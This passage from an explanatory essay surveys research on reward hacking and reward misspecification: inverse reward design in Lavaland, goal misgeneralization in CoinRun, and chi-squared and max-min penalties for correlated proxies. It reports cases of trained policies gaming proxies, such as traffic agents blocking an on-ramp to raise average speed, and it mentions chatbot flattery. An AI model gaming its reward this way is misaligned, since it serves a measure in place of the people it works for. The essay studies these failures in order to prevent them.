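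The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. They acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers and length also makes answers worse, the error and the true value are not independent.

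Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and answers from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for text that one of the models would score especially highly. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This result is reassuring for that model, but future reward models may have different errors.

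A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, so designers can rule out this failure by using a pass-or-fail test or a rubric score between 0 and 1. Rules for combining several reward models' scores offer less protection. If one of five models gives an answer an extra 1,000 points by mistake, the mean rises by 200, while the minimum and the median hardly change. If all five make the same mistake, the mean, minimum and median all rise by 1,000.

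## Treating the written reward as evidence: new environments and worst cases

An ensemble cannot reject an answer that all its members overrate. Designers can instead keep one written reward and have the system treat it as evidence about the true objective. This evidence is strong in the conditions the designers wrote the reward for and weak elsewhere.

### Inferring what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with an engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot meets lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight across it. But her tests contained no lava, so a reward with that penalty would have produced the same behaviour in them. The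 missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

*Inverse reward design* turns this argument into a calculation. It assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain on a route. It also assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

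A large β means the designer rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then combines this formula with a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible true rewards beforehand.

In this invented example, the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1. The designer could write a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the dirt reward. If the true penalty for a grass cell is 3, the dirt route totals 6 and the grass route 12. With β = 1, the probability that she would write the dirt reward is then 1/(1 + e^−6) = 0.998. If the true penalty is 1, the totals are 6 and 4, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12. If both penalties were equally likely beforehand, her choice raises the probability of the higher one to 89%. With β = 0.1,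 which assumes a careless designer, it would rise to only 59%.

Neither route contains lava, so lava's value doesn't enter either calculation and its probabilities do not change. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true rewards need not be the same as the rewards a designer could write. For example, a designer who can only refer to dirt and grass may still care about lava.

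The full calculation is harder because it involves comparing the written reward with every other reward the designer might have written and working out how the robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. One treats the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

### Choosing a route across unknown ground

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a new map has a short route over four cells of dirt and two of lava, and a long route over ten cells of dirt. The prior gives equal probability to three values for a cell of lava.

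| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −204 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +100 | 196 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −204 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the short route, just like a robot that reads the reward literally. Uncertainty changes a robot's behaviour only if the robot also avoids risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one. They acknowledge that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so it would take the long route even if the two cells contained gold.

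The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it scored both routes relative to the short one, the short route would always score 0. The long route would score −206 in the case where lava is worth +100, so the robot would take the short route over the lava. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features of behaviour in training.

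*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid, and counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in the test, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The designer could have based the reward on either sensor, so the robot went to a target on which both agreed. The result is much like applying the minimum rule to two proxies.

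A more realistic version gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell and no feature for lava. The method still kept the robot away from lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Lavaland is a small test of the method, which requires that the robot know the environment for which the designer wrote the reward and that the prior include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers' errors are random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

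### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong lesson

A correct reward can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

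*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal. In the coin game, going right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in training, and going right appears to be easier to learn. A planner that optimised the written reward directly would have gone for the coin. The trained policy does not use the reward when it acts, so its behaviour in a new level depends on the habits that training reinforced.

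More varied training is an effective remedy if the designers know what to vary. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

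In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the goal after training. Their method compared images from the original levels with images from 50 new ones, without any rewards from the new levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. They then tested four agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

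| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Maximises the candidate that a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Hedging between the two rewards added 6.3 percentage points to the standard agent's result, and having a person choose between two pictures doubled that gain. These figures need independent confirmation, because the method is proprietary and the company that owns it ran the test. The agent also had access to the new levels before the test, and a designer cannot arrange such access for conditions that nobody foresees.

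### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Inverse reward design requires a description of the training environment and a prior over true rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires less, starting from the reference policy and the situations, or *states*, in which it acts. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

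The definition excludes measures unrelated to the objective, but it allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states that the reference policy never reaches. In one traffic simulation, for example, a few autonomous cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward depends mainly on short journey times, while the proxy rewards high average speed. The two correlate when the autonomous cars drive much as people do. But a policy optimised for the proxy makes those cars block the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars stuck behind them never arrive.

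Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the reference policy, as the KL penalty in language-model training does. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in a given state, while theirs compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to those of the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects this change. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

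The second change replaces KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = average, under the new policy, of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1.

In the earlier example of a policy that comes to give one of two answers 90% of the time, the KL divergence was about 10 times as large when the reference policy had given that answer 1% of the time instead of half the time. The same change raises χ² from 0.64 to 80, a factor of 125, so χ² is a much stronger deterrent to behaviour that used to be rare. Training then maximises

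average proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty.

The researchers tested the method in five environments. Two were traffic and diabetes treatment. The third simulated lockdown policy in a pandemic, and its proxy left out political cost. The fourth simulated a robot watering tomatoes, and its proxy also rewarded standing at a sprinkler. The fifth was a chatbot trained on a small reward model, with a larger reward model supplying the "true" reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and each column has its own scale.

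| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
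| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended well below the reference. The χ² penalty on occupancy prevented this in all five environments. In traffic and diabetes treatment, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, perhaps because good policies there differ too much from the reference.

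These figures are best cases because Laidlaw and colleagues report each type of penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the strength this way would need a proxy less.

### The worst reward consistent with the correlation

Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst of them. Their *max-min* objective is

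maximise, over policies, the lowest average reward under any R that has correlation r with the proxy.

To see what this involves, put both rewards on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Then

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder.

The remainder has no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and is otherwise unknown. Let p be the new policy's average proxy reward on this scale. If the remainder is as unfavourable to the new policy as it can be, the policy's average true reward is

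r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

This is also a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference, because the reference scores 0. Laidlaw and colleagues had derived a looser bound, (p − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r. The table gives both bounds for a policy that raises the proxy by two standard deviations.

| Correlation r | χ² | Looser bound | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
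| 0.5 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −3.75 | −2.46 |

The proxy gain is the same in every row. If the correlation is 0.9, this gain guarantees a large true gain when the policy stays fairly close to the reference, but almost none when the policy moves further away. If the correlation is 0.5 and the policy moves that far, the true reward could fall sharply.

Both bounds require that the new policy never visit a state-action pair that has zero frequency under the reference policy. The correlation r is an average over the reference policy's behaviour, so the true reward for a pair that never occurs under that policy could be minus a million without changing r. Even a very rare visit to such a pair removes the guarantee, because computing χ² would then require dividing by zero.

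In practice, nobody can observe all these frequencies, so both methods train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate the ratio of frequencies. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier in the original occupancy method had barely learned. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed near 1.4, about what guessing would give. Longer training brought it down to around 0.2.

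### Average and worst-case results

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in the same five environments. The table below gives scores in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, whose own score is set to 0. The worst case leaves out visits to states and actions that appeared new.

| Environment | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, max-min |
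|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.71 |
| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment, by very large factors in traffic and the pandemic. Part of the improvement came from the better classifier. In diabetes treatment, giving the occupancy method the same classifier training raised its worst case from −27.5 to −8.79, nearly three quarters of the way to the max-min result. In the tomato environment, the occupancy method with the same training had a worst case of −1.09, better than max-min.

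Max-min's caution made its gain over the reference smaller than the other method's in three environments, by 25% in traffic, 27% with tomatoes and 35% for the chatbot. For the chatbot, it still did better than a pessimistic ensemble. Max-min raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.32 on the original scale, while the ensemble raised it to 16.12.

The worst-case figures are less reassuring than the comparison suggests, because all five max-min policies have a negative worst case. The reference policy's worst case is 0, since by definition it scores 0 under every reward in the set. By the method's own criterion, keeping the reference policy would have been better, so the trained policies cannot be the best solutions to the max-min problem. The case for using them has to rest on their true rewards, which were above the reference policy's in all five environments, and on their performance under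 other plausible rewards. When Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments, the max-min policies did better on average than the reference policy.

In the tomato simulation, each method's worst case depends partly on the true reward in new states. The occupancy method spent 0.025% of its time in states and actions that did not appear in 1,000 sampled runs of the reference policy, compared with 0.001% for max-min. If the true reward there were −10,000, the occupancy method's worst case would fall from −1.51 to −4.01, while max-min's would fall only from −1.37 to −1.47. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the classifier found no new situations. Liu and colleagues suspect it may have been unable to detect them.

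### What the linear version makes readable

The worst reward in the general method can be any function, so a designer may learn little from it. A linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. It then searches only for the worst weights, which a person can read.

The restriction also rules out many implausible rewards. With the proxy's features, the linear method's worst case was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic, both improvements over the reference policy, unlike the general results. But the proxy leaves out part of the true reward in each environment, journey time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

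In the pandemic evaluation, political cost had by far the largest worst-case weight for the linear policy, at 0.97. A designer who saw this would know the policy was vulnerable on political cost and could add a term for it. But the weight appeared only because the evaluators had included political cost as a feature.

The weights can also be hard to interpret. In traffic, Liu and colleagues conclude from the weights during training that acceleration is the main weakness and that the distance between cars hardly matters. From the weights of the finished policies, they conclude that distance is the most exposed feature and acceleration one of the least. A designer would repair different parts of the reward depending on which analysis they used.

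### Guessing the correlation

Both methods need r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how many of these policies earned more true reward than the reference policy.

| Environment | Value of r the researchers chose | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
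| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Only 13 of the 36 policies beat the reference. The others meet the definition of reward hacking, although their training was meant to prevent it. Very low values of r should make a policy more cautious, but they also did badly, another sign that training did not find the best solution. The researchers say they chose r by the best worst-case result, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. All four choices beat the reference, so this rule worked better than choosing r at random would have.

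A designer can estimate r by measuring the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If 103 independent observations gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the interval to be safe. Measuring the sample requires an anchor metric, but one too slow or expensive for training would be good enough.

An estimate of r also goes out of date. The theory covers changes in the policy's behaviour within a fixed environment, so it does not cover a new road layout that makes average speed a poorer guide to journey times under every policy, including the reference policy. Suppose designers measured r as 0.9 and trained a policy with p = 2 and χ² = 5, for a guaranteed gain of 1.36. If the correlation has since fallen to 0.2 and nothing else has changed, the lower bound on the gain is −0.58. The training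 score would be the same, because it depends on the proxy and the old value of r. The new layout may also have made the reference policy a poor standard, in which case a penalty for departing from it would make the trained policy less likely to adapt.

### When to ask a person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be central to solving the problem. A question is most useful when only a few interpretations remain, they call for different actions, and a person can easily tell which is right. In CoinRun, a single choice between two pictures added as much benefit as hedging already had. In the traffic simulation, anyone who saw the blocked on-ramp could have rejected the policy without knowing r.

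The lava example shows how to put a value on an answer. The cautious robot always takes the long route and scores −10. A robot that first learned the value of lava would score −10, −4 or 196, an average of about 61, so it should ask if asking lowers its score by less than about 71 points. If gold were impossible and lava were worth either −100 or 0, the average with an answer would be −7. The answer would then add only 3 points, and taking the long route without asking might be better.

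Caution is also better when there is no time to ask, as when a car is merging, or when the person cannot judge the result. The ChatGPT users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery would probably have approved of it if asked directly. Caution is safer, too, when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody yet knows enough to answer.

Either course depends on the system detecting that something is new. When the Lavaland classifier labelled lava as a target, the robot had no reason to ask about it or avoid it. Designers who expect such errors need to check samples of behaviour even when the system reports no uncertainty, and to stop when the outcome gets worse.
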